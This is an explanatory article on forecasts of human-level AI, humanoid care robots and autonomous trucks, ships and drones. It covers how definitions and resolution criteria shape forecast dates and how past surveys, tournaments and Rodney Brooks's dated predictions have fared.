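# Forecasts for human-level AI, humanoid caretakers and driverless freight over the next decade

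## What exactly is being forecast, and what would count as getting there?

Forecasts of advanced automation are estimates of when machines will be able to do work that now needs people, or of when they will actually be doing it. Five milestones matter most from 2026 to 2036. Human-level AI is software that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Humanoid caretakers are roughly human-shaped robots that look after old, ill or disabled people. The other three concern freight: driverless trucks, crewless cargo ships and cargo drones. Published dates for the same milestone can differ by decades.

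Some of that spread is real disagreement about technology, and some comes from forecasters using the same name for different things. "Driverless trucks by 2028" could mean one test run with an engineer in the passenger seat or a fleet that hauls a tenth of a country's goods, and a forecaster could be right about one and badly wrong about the other.

### Human-level AI

Human-level AI is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the future of AI in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, quoted that definition in January 2026 and complained that people can interpret phrases like "virtually all" and "cognitive tasks" in wildly different ways. Forecasters who want a usable date have therefore written stricter definitions,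 but these differ.

High-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, has the longest survey history. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) told AI researchers that HLMI exists when unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They meant this to be harder than the definition in an earlier survey, which required only that a machine do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. As worded, the definition includes physical work such as plumbing and nursing. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) used the same definition in a 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so HLMI could arrive while nearly everyone still has a job.

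Both surveys asked a separate group of respondents about the full automation of labor, the point at which machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 the combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for tasks but not until 2116 for occupations, though it is hard to see which jobs would be left once machines could do every task. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ. They suggest that people may picture physical work when they think about jobs but not when they think about tasks, or that respondents may have considered whether employers would use the machines instead of whether the machines could do the jobs.

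*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organization RAND, makes that second slip. It describes the occupations question as requiring economic deployment, although respondents were told to disregard adoption. In places it also attributes the older and easier "most human professions" wording to the survey that produced the 2047 date.

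The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly polls AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy, and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in past forecasting tournaments). Its test, given in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), is more exact. A commercially available AI system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each primarily non-physical occupation. The AI is compared with how professionals performed in 2025, and running it may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

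An AI could pass this test without being able to handle physical objects, which makes it much easier than HLMI in that respect. The cost limit is also looser, since HLMI has to be cheaper than a person. But a model that a company keeps to itself would not pass, however capable it was. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also leaves out motor skills and touch. Its standard is the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which is a lower bar than the best tenth of every profession.

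The Automated Coder milestone is narrower still. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The test compares the value of the AI without the engineers to the value of the engineers without the AI, so a company that passes it may well keep both. The milestone covers one occupation and no physical work, so it is a step toward human-level AI, and a forecast date for it is not a date for human-level AI. It is also hard to observe, because no company is likely to face the choice. The same forecasters have a separate milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, for systems at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

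A few definitions do include the physical world. *Physical AI* (2026) sets out a goal called physical AGI, a system that can act reliably in the physical world and solve unfamiliar problems there about as well as capable humans. Cotra's own proposal, a "self-sufficient AI population", goes much further. It means AI systems, together with the chips, power plants and robots that keep them running, that could go on copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. This would require capable AI, and also robots that somebody had already built and put to work.

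### Robots that look after people

"Care" covers jobs that vary widely in difficulty. Physical help means getting a person out of bed, washing them, or helping them use the toilet. The robot has to support some of the weight of someone who may be frail, confused or frightened, and a mistake can break a hip. Household chores, such as laundry and dishes, also need capable hands, but dropping a plate does little harm. Company and reminders don't need hands, so a speaker can remind someone to take their pills.

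A caretaker robot, strictly speaking, gives bodily help. A humanoid that folds towels in an elderly person's apartment is a chore robot, even if its maker advertises it for elder care. A machine can also give bodily help without having a human shape, as a motorized hoist does when it helps someone out of bed.

Home robots raise one more complication: teleoperation, in which a person controls the machine from a distance. If a worker in another city steers the robot using its cameras, the household is still getting human labor. That may be a good service, but it is weak evidence that robots can give care by themselves.

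### Trucks, ships and drones

The standard scale of driving automation for road vehicles comes from SAE International, an engineering body, and runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 4 the system does all the driving and can bring the vehicle to a safe state without human help, but only within set limits, such as certain highways or weather conditions. A Level 4 truck may still carry a safety driver, because the level describes only what the system can do. "Driverless" means that nobody on board could take control, though remote staff may still be helping.

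The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has distinguished four degrees of ship autonomy. In the first, seafarers run the ship with automated support. In the second, the ship is controlled remotely with seafarers still on board, and in the third, remotely with nobody on board. In the fourth, the ship makes its own decisions. Real ships will not fit neatly into these categories. Kasimatis, in *What IMO’s MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, expects functions to become autonomous one by one, and notes that under the IMO's new voluntary code a master stays responsible for the ship even from ashore. The *Yara Birkeland*, a container ship widely described as autonomous, has operated under human supervision since 2022.

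For drones, the key term is "beyond visual line of sight" (BVLOS), which means flight that the operator cannot watch directly. Carrying freight over any useful distance requires it. A BVLOS drone need not be autonomous, since a pilot can fly it through a video link. "Freight drone" can mean a small aircraft carrying a takeout meal or an uncrewed plane carrying a ton of cargo.

### From a demonstration to a large market share

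Four stages apply to all the physical milestones:

- **Demonstration.** The machine does the job at least once, usually on a route or in a room that its makers chose, often with staff standing by.
- **First paid service.** A customer pays for the work, with nobody on board and nobody in direct control. A safety driver or a teleoperator disqualifies it; occasional remote advice does not.
- **Routine service in one region.** The machine does the work day after day, in ordinary conditions, and customers can count on it.
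- **A large share of the market.** The machines do enough of the work, say a tenth of a country's truck freight, to change how many people the industry hires.

Company announcements are usually about the first two stages, while people worried about jobs or who will look after their parents mostly care about the last two.

For AI in general, Sarma and colleagues make a similar distinction between a capability existing somewhere, products that put it into wide use, and measurable effects on society. They point out that a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be correct. It is unclear how long the gaps between these stages last. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across whole sectors came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months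 of its launch. The timeline for trucks, ships and robots will probably be closer to that of electricity, because a company can offer new software to millions of people in a day, but somebody has to build, insure and maintain every truck.

### How to read a forecast

A forecast that gives a single year leaves out most of what the forecaster believes. A probability distribution is more complete because it gives the chance that the event will have happened by each date. The median is the date when that chance reaches 50%, so the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to come after it as before.

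Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, show how much a median can leave out. In August 2026 each of them gave dates for Automated Coder. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030, a little over two years apart. But Kokotajlo was 90% sure that it would happen by April 2030, and Lifland reached 90% only in October 2070. Someone who had heard just the medians would have thought they nearly agreed. (They have since moved earlier: in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote that they all expected an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers, a harder milestone, to arrive in 2027.)

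Both sets of dates are conditional forecasts. The August dates assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, and the November dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments imposed a long pause, a late arrival would not show that the forecasters were wrong.

Another kind of condition, which is easy to miss, is that the event happens at all. In spring 2026 the median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that AGI, on the panel's definition, would exist before 2100. If it did, the median year was 2050. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 80% of 50%, or 40%, so a headline saying that experts expect AGI by 2050 would be misleading. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. The experts put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the ordinary median falls somewhere in the later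 2050s. This is approximate, because it treats the medians of a group as if they were one person's beliefs.

A forecast also depends on its resolution criteria, the written test that decides whether the event has happened. LEAP's AGI question resolves when more than half of the panelists agree that AGI exists, so strictly it is a forecast of what the panel will think. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* first presented 23% as the probability of a scenario of rapid AI progress. Readers objected that panelists had estimated what share of the panel would later pick that scenario as the closest match to reality, and the institute corrected the wording. That share can differ widely from the probability that most of the panel picks the scenario. A panelist who was certain of a 23-to-77 split would give no chance to a majority choosing rapid progress.

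Prediction platforms need a test that anyone can check. Sarma and colleagues argue that this requirement narrows what the platforms forecast and probably makes their dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

Even the form of the question affects the forecast. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the year in which HLMI would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the first group's median was 17 years away and the second group's was 34.

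A small invented example shows what definitions can do without any disagreement at all. Suppose that Vera and Tom have read the same evidence and hold exactly the same beliefs:

| By the end of | Chance that AI outperforms professionals at non-physical work | Chance that machines can do every task, physical work included |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 5% |
| 2034 | 50% | 20% |
| 2042 | 75% | 50% |
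| 2050 | 85% | 70% |

A journalist asks Vera and Tom when human-level AI will arrive. Vera has something like the LEAP test in mind and says 2034. Tom is thinking of HLMI and says 2042. The article reports an eight-year disagreement, but no new fact about AI could settle it, because they are answering different questions. The disagreement would disappear if the journalist asked them both about the same definition.

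Different definitions do not explain all the disagreement between forecasts. Cotra gives an earlier date than the median LEAP expert for a far harder milestone, a self-sufficient AI population that would need mines, chip factories and a great many robots. In January 2026, Cotra thought this more likely than not within ten years. A few months later, LEAP experts gave a median date of 2050, although they were asked only about non-physical work and told to assume that AGI would come this century.

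## How have earlier forecasts of these milestones turned out?

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. They couldn't, and people still quote the prediction as a warning about AI forecasts. Other early forecasters were more cautious. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled people at a lecture series at University College London, and most of them thought something like human-level machine intelligence would take fifty years or more (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, 2019). They were right that it would not arrive before 2022.

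Simon was only one person, and "fifty years or more" has no end date. A fair score requires a forecast with a date or a probability, and an event that outsiders can check. Many later surveys lack the checkable event. In 2018 Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked people at AI conferences what share of paid human tasks machines could feasibly do. The median answers were 21.5% at the time, 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The five years ended in 2023, but we can't tell whether 40% was right because nobody tracks that share.

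### What AI researchers expected in 2016

The best-known forecasts that outsiders can score come from the first survey by Grace and colleagues, in May and June 2016. They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. Respondents had spent less time in the field than non-respondents (8.6 years versus 11.1) and had fewer citations, but Grace and colleagues considered the differences small.

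Besides HLMI, AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked when AI would reach 32 narrower milestones, from winning at poker to writing a bestseller. Each respondent was asked about four of these at random, so each date is based on a few dozen people's answers. A milestone counted as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could achieve it within a year of deciding to. Respondents expected 20 of the 32 to be feasible within ten years, by the middle of 2026.

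| Task | Median date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new levels of the game Angry Birds | 2019 | Still unmet in January 2022 |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Met in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee | 2022 | Unmet in February 2023, and probably still unmet |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players, working from video of the screen | 2022 | Still unmet in January 2022 |
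| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | Met |
| Write simple programs in Python | 2024 | Met by February 2023 |
| Assemble any Lego set | 2024 | Probably unmet |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | Met early |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | Met more than twenty years early |

The researchers' forecasts looked too optimistic at first. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counted two milestones met by January 2022, when the 2016 answers implied about four, though chance could explain the difference. Both successes were games, but so were some of the notable failures. DeepMind's AlphaStar had reached the top 0.15% of StarCraft players on the European server but had not beaten the very best. Angry Birds had the earliest predicted date of any milestone on the list,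 and no large lab had made a serious attempt at it.

A year later, in February 2023, Levermore (2023) of Rethink Priorities judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened, against about 9 that the researchers would have expected. Levermore also gave their forecasts a Brier score, which averages the squared gap between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. The researchers got 0.21. Their score would have been worse if all their dates had been 1.5 times as far away (about 0.27) or closer by the same factor (0.29), so as a group they leaned neither early nor late. Progress was faster than they expected in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

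Scores like these depend on judgment calls. Zhang and colleagues counted the milestone of beating professional testers at all Atari games as met in March 2020, by DeepMind's program Agent57, but Levermore did not count it. The median date also depends on the statistical method. Grace and colleagues averaged the respondents' probability curves and got 2025 for Atari, while Zhang and colleagues combined the same answers differently and got late 2033. Measured against March 2020, the forecast was five years too late by the first method and more than thirteen by the second.

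Levermore marked the essay and translation milestones as unmet three months after ChatGPT came out. Language models have since met the survey's standard for both, and they met the essay milestone well before its forecast date of 2026. The essay only had to pass plagiarism detectors, which look for copied text, not the newer software that tries to detect AI writing.

The largest errors were in mathematics. The researchers gave AI even odds of routinely devising and proving publishable theorems unaided by about 2060. By the end of 2026, AI systems had proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Whether they do this "routinely and autonomously", as the wording requires, is arguable, but nobody would now put the even-odds date as late as 2060. Researchers had begun to correct their forecasts long before 2026. When Zhang and colleagues surveyed a new sample in 2019,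 the median date for the Putnam milestone was 29 years earlier than the one given in the 2016 survey.

Very few of the 32 milestones require a physical robot. The forecast date for folding laundry was the start of 2022, the date for assembling Lego was late 2024, and the date for a two-legged robot to outrun the fastest people over five kilometers was 2028. Only laundry was overdue when Levermore wrote that robotics had gone slower than expected. Robots have since folded laundry in demonstrations, but the milestone requires them to work as fast as a store employee. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in January 2026 that the grasping in humanoid makers' videos was still painfully slow, and that none of them had shown a hand handling several small objects at once. If he is right, robots could not yet meet the Lego milestone either.

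Truck driving was on a separate list of occupations, with a median date of 2027, which has not quite arrived. The question was when machines *could* do the job better and more cheaply than people, and a few driverless trucks on chosen highways are not enough to settle that. A miss in 2027 would not discredit the forecast, because in the version of the question that asked for a number of years, the median respondent gave a 50% chance within ten years but reached 90% only after twenty, in 2036.

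### The 2022 forecasting tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By September 2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the probability that each group had assigned to what then happened in AI:

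| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (contest mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. One such surprise doesn't prove that the forecasting was bad, since events given a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, but they weren't independent, because all four followed from the rapid improvement of language models. The tournament ended shortly before ChatGPT made that improvement widely obvious.

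The experts did better than the superforecasters on these questions, and they also expected advanced AI sooner. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports a median date of 2046 for the experts and 2060 for the superforecasters. The experts' better results are only weak evidence that their long-range date is more reliable, because they come from just four linked questions and the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions.

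By contrast, forecasters overestimated progress in green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tons that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median expert 600,000.

The institute also compared forecasters with two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the rule that extends the trend.

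### One year ahead: the forecasts for 2025

A survey by the website AI Digest suggests that forecasters adjusted after seeing language models improve, at least for benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast where AI would be at the end of the year. The research organization Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, which has since moved its own dates for advanced AI earlier.

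| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems, where 1 is the human expert level | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: problems from hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
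| OpenAI raises its risk rating for cybersecurity | Low | 60% chance | Yes, to medium |
| OpenAI raises its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Medium | 30% chance | Yes, to high |
| OpenAI raises its rating for AI acting autonomously | Low | 65% chance | Yes, to medium |
| OpenAI raises its rating for persuasion | Medium | 40% chance | None; OpenAI dropped the category |
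| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two benchmark forecasts were almost exact, including the one for FrontierMath. That one is less impressive because some forecasters answered after OpenAI's o3 had already raised the top score from 2% to 24%. Forecasters overestimated the top score on SWE-bench Verified by about seven points. They underestimated scores on OSWorld and especially Cybench, where some thought labs would avoid publishing high scores that made their models look dangerous.

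The forecasters also underrated how much AI could help people without much training to make biological and similar weapons, which was the main reason for their low figure on that risk rating. Their largest error was on revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date, and the true one was probably about $6.4 billion. That does not explain the error, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, far short of what the companies reached. Public concern rose much less than the forecasters expected.

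AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through its newsletter and social media, so they were not typical of the public or even of researchers. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Their good results in forecasting benchmarks do little to support that date, because the respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 did just as well, and if anything slightly better. Two people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive, because they interpret the scores differently. The Forecasting Research Institute found something similar in its tournament, where participants' short-run accuracy had almost no relation to their views on long-run risks.

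### Brooks and "no earlier than"

None of the 2025 questions concerned robots or vehicles. The longest-running public record of forecasts on those topics is by Rodney Brooks, who built humanoid robots at MIT and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. On January 1, 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to score them every year until 2050.

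Most of Brooks's predictions take the form "no earlier than". For instance, he wrote that electric cars would reach 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027. A smaller number say that an event will happen "by" a given date, and a few say "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

Around 2017, many companies were promising driverless cars within a few years. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reproduces a chart of twenty such promises by executives. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's account none had come true. He judged that his own predictions had held up "pretty well" and that overall he had been slightly too optimistic. In August, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he scored seven more of his predictions before their dates had arrived. He marked six correct, including one about robots that give elderly people physical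 help, and admitted that the seventh had been too optimistic. That left 19 open, none of them dated before 2030.

A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event comes before the date, which limits how much credit Brooks's record deserves. If he predicts "no earlier than 2028" and the event happens in 2060, he still counts as correct, although anyone who had planned for 2028 would have been badly misled. Someone who knew nothing about cars could have written "no earlier than 2026" beside all eighteen of the executives' promises and been right every time.

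Brooks also grades his own predictions, but he does not apply the same definition of "driverless" to all of them. He predicted that fifty large American cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028. He originally meant cars with no human help, but in August he agreed to count services like Waymo's, in which remote staff can give a stuck car instructions. This change makes the prediction easier to disprove, though the added risk is small because Waymo is aiming for only about ten cities by the end of 2026. He also predicted that no major city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pickup and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo already runs something close to that in San Francisco. Brooks acknowledges that it looks and feels like what he described, but he does not count it, because it relies on remote staff and the cars are more restricted than human drivers in where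 they stop. Under the looser definition, this prediction would probably have failed.

The "by" dates are a fairer test because Brooks misses them if he is too optimistic. He predicted that tourist flights to the edge of space would be running more than once a week by 2026. Neither company in the business is currently flying passengers, and he concedes the miss. He also expected some major city to ban human-driven cars from a sizable area by 2031, but now seriously doubts that date. Brooks's "by" dates have tended to be too early, although many readers in 2018 took him for a pessimist.

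### Does software come early and hardware late?

So far, software seems to arrive sooner than forecasters expect, and machines that work in the physical world later. The tournament is the best evidence for this, because the same group of people was too cautious about AI and too hopeful about green technology, such as hydrogen plants. But findings about hydrogen plants may not apply to robots, and the rest of the evidence is narrower than one would expect from the number of forecasts.

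Nearly all the software milestones that arrived earlier than forecast were tasks that language models turned out to be good at, such as writing, coding and mathematics. The StarCraft and Angry Birds milestones, which also involved only software, arrived later than forecast. By 2025 forecasters had largely caught up on benchmarks, sometimes predicting too much progress and sometimes too little. The early arrivals may therefore reflect one technology that surprised nearly everyone once, rather than a constant tendency to underestimate software.

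There is even less evidence on forecasts about physical machines. The 2016 survey provides forecasts for two tasks, folding laundry and assembling Lego. The executives' eighteen broken promises all concern self-driving cars, so they are closer to one failure than to eighteen separate ones. Adding hydrogen, carbon capture, electric cars and space tourism gives perhaps half a dozen technologies, and only a few of them resemble a caretaker robot or a driverless truck.

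The software forecasts also came mostly from researchers and superforecasters with nothing to sell, while many of the worst hardware forecasts came from executives who needed investors. Company dates for trucks, ships and drones have slipped as well. Some of hardware's apparent lateness may therefore reflect optimistic sales talk. The executives were also promising products, whereas the researchers in 2016 were asked only what a good lab could do. On the 2025 revenue question, which did require forecasters to predict software sales, sales were almost twice the forecast.

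The rule looks stronger than it is because people tend to remember the predictions that failed. Simon's prediction is famous because it failed, and hardly anyone quotes the majority in Michie's poll. Executives' promises end up on charts when they are bold and wrong. Successes can also be left out of the record because nobody made a prediction about them. SpaceX had launched its Falcon 9 rocket 46 times when Brooks published his list, and 582 times by January 2026, growth of about 38% a year in a very physical business. Brooks calls the scale very surprising, but it does not appear in his tables because he had made no prediction about Falcon 9.

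## When do experts and forecasters expect human-level AI, and why do their dates differ so much?

Current forecasts of human-level AI run from 2027 to the second half of this century. In November 2026 several forecasters moved their dates earlier. Sentinel, a group that watches for global catastrophes, brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028, as Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a similar change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Earlier in the year Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

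The researcher Ege Erdil still expects a longer wait. In the November 27 debate *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029.

| Forecaster | Forecast made | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 |
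| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | 2027 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI | By January 2029 |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI and Tesla | December 2024 | AI more intelligent than all humans combined | By 2030 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
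| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | August 2025 | AI with all human cognitive capabilities | 2030 to 2035 |
| Metaculus users | September 2026 | General AI, including some robotic skill | 2033 (median) |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 (median) |
| LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | AGI, non-physical work only | 2047 (median, if it comes before 2100) |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | AGI, non-physical work only | 2050 (median, if it comes before 2100) |
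| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 (even odds) |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | 2116 (even odds) |

The company heads' statements are the vaguest of these, and all are more than a year old. Altman said only that AGI would "probably" arrive during President Trump's second term. Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human by the end of 2025, but people could still beat it at many tasks then. The date Amodei forecast is still a year away. Hassabis was the most cautious of the four, although he added that AGI might come at the early end of his range.

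### The Metaculus questions

Metaculus is a website where anyone can post forecasts and build up a record. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) is its main question on AGI, and about 1,800 people have answered it. A single AI system has to meet all the criteria. It must pass a two-hour Turing test, in which human judges converse with it and try to tell it from a person. The judges can send it pictures and sound, and are told to ask questions that might expose a machine. The system must also do well on exam questions and programming problems, and have enough robotic skill to assemble a complicated model car from instructions. Manifold, a play-money betting site, has a copy of the question with the same title and criteria.

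In mid-October 2025 the median date was October 2033. The Longterm Wiki's saved copy from March 15, 2026 shows September 2032. On September 4, 2026, a reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog gave the date as February 2033, only eight months earlier than the October 2025 figure after nearly a year of fast progress. The model car may be part of the reason, since someone who expects software to do all office work by 2028 could still doubt that a robot will be able to handle small plastic parts. The reader's figure also predates most of that autumn's advances in mathematics.

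Anthony (2020) posted an easier question, about a "weakly general" system that needs no robotic skill. In October 2025 its median forecast was August 2027, about six years earlier than the main question's. Forecasters were also very unsure about the main question. Its median in late October was June 2033, but the middle half of the combined forecast ran from October 2028 to June 2045.

### LEAP's date of 2050

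The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gives a much later date and published more detail about how it reached that date. The panel began in 2025 with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters answer the same questions. The eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and at least 264 experts and superforecasters took part.

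LEAP's test for AGI covers only non-physical tasks and requires AI to perform at the level of a 90th-percentile professional. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement describes a harder test, in which AI must beat the top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks. Anyone who answered with the harder test in mind would probably have given a later date.

The median expert gave only an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, so the overall median falls in the later 2050s rather than in 2050. Assuming AGI comes this century, the experts gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, so the overall chance by then is 80% of 25%, or 20%. That is high enough to matter to anyone planning a career or a pension, but it isn't apparent from the headline date of 2050.

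The multiplication is only approximate, because the person in the middle of the group on one question may not be in the middle on the other. Take three invented panelists:

| Panelist | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2039, if it comes before 2100 | Overall chance by 2039 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Ben | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| Chloe | 40% | 25% | 10% |

The medians of the first two columns are 80% and 25%, which multiply to 20%, but the median of the panelists' own overall chances is 10%. Multiplying the medians would give the exact answer if panelists ranked in the same order by how confident they were that AGI will come and by how soon they expected it. The two rankings probably tend to match among real panelists, so 20% may not be far off.

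LEAP's date also needs updating. The panel has completed at least two more waves, but the Forecasting Research Institute's summaries of them, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, don't include a new date for AGI. The second of those waves closed on July 7, so the panel's published date doesn't account for what happened in the autumn.

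### One survey, two dates 69 years apart

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, in what AI Impacts thinks is probably the largest survey of AI researchers ever. To combine the 1,714 answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, showing how their probability rises over time, and then averaged the curves. The average reaches 50% in 2047, which does not mean that half the researchers expect HLMI by then. An average of 50% could also come from one camp that is nearly certain HLMI will arrive by that year and another that thinks it almost impossible.

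Other respondents answered a question about occupations instead of tasks, and their average forecast doesn't reach a 50% chance until 2116. The survey assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar beliefs about AI. Yet their dates are 69 years apart, three times the gap between Amodei's 2027 and LEAP's 2050.

This is a framing effect, in which people answer nearly the same question differently depending on how it is asked. The words "task" and "occupation" may not be the whole cause. Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations group first answered questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may have made it harder to imagine that machines could do everything.

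Since the 2022 survey, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation had moved 48 years earlier. The direction of change therefore seems more trustworthy than either date.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the answers about tasks and occupations. In that analysis, the median expert gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2048 at about 1% or less. One could accurately report from the same survey that researchers expect either a 50% chance by 2047 or a 20% chance by 2048.

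### Where the disagreement comes from

Differences in definition seem unlikely to explain all of the gap between Metaculus and LEAP, whose overall median is about 25 years later. Metaculus forecasters have to allow for robotic skill, which LEAP leaves out, and which should make their date later, not earlier. LEAP's test is harder in other ways, since an AI could pass exams and hold a convincing conversation without being able to do a good accountant's job.

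The dates may also differ because different people answer. People choose whether to forecast AGI on Metaculus, and those who do may be the ones who already expect it soon. LEAP invited its experts, including many who do not build AI. Within LEAP, however, forecasts seem to differ little by profession. In the first three waves, the Forecasting Research Institute compared groups of experts 408 times and found statistically significant differences in 32 comparisons, or 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%.

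That result is weak evidence about views at the companies building the most advanced AI, because only 20 of the 76 industry panelists worked at one of five leading AI companies. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&amp;D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found that those at universities were more skeptical of explosive growth than those at such companies. Twenty-five interviews cannot establish how wide that divide is, or whether it exists because working at a lab changes people's minds or because labs hire people who already agree.

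The date of a survey also matters. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that in December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median estimate was about 2054. In September 2026, AI seems to have solved one of the seven, on the Navier-Stokes equations for the flow of fluids, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Researchers whose date for human-level AI assumed that AI wouldn't solve such problems until the 2050s now have good reason to change it.

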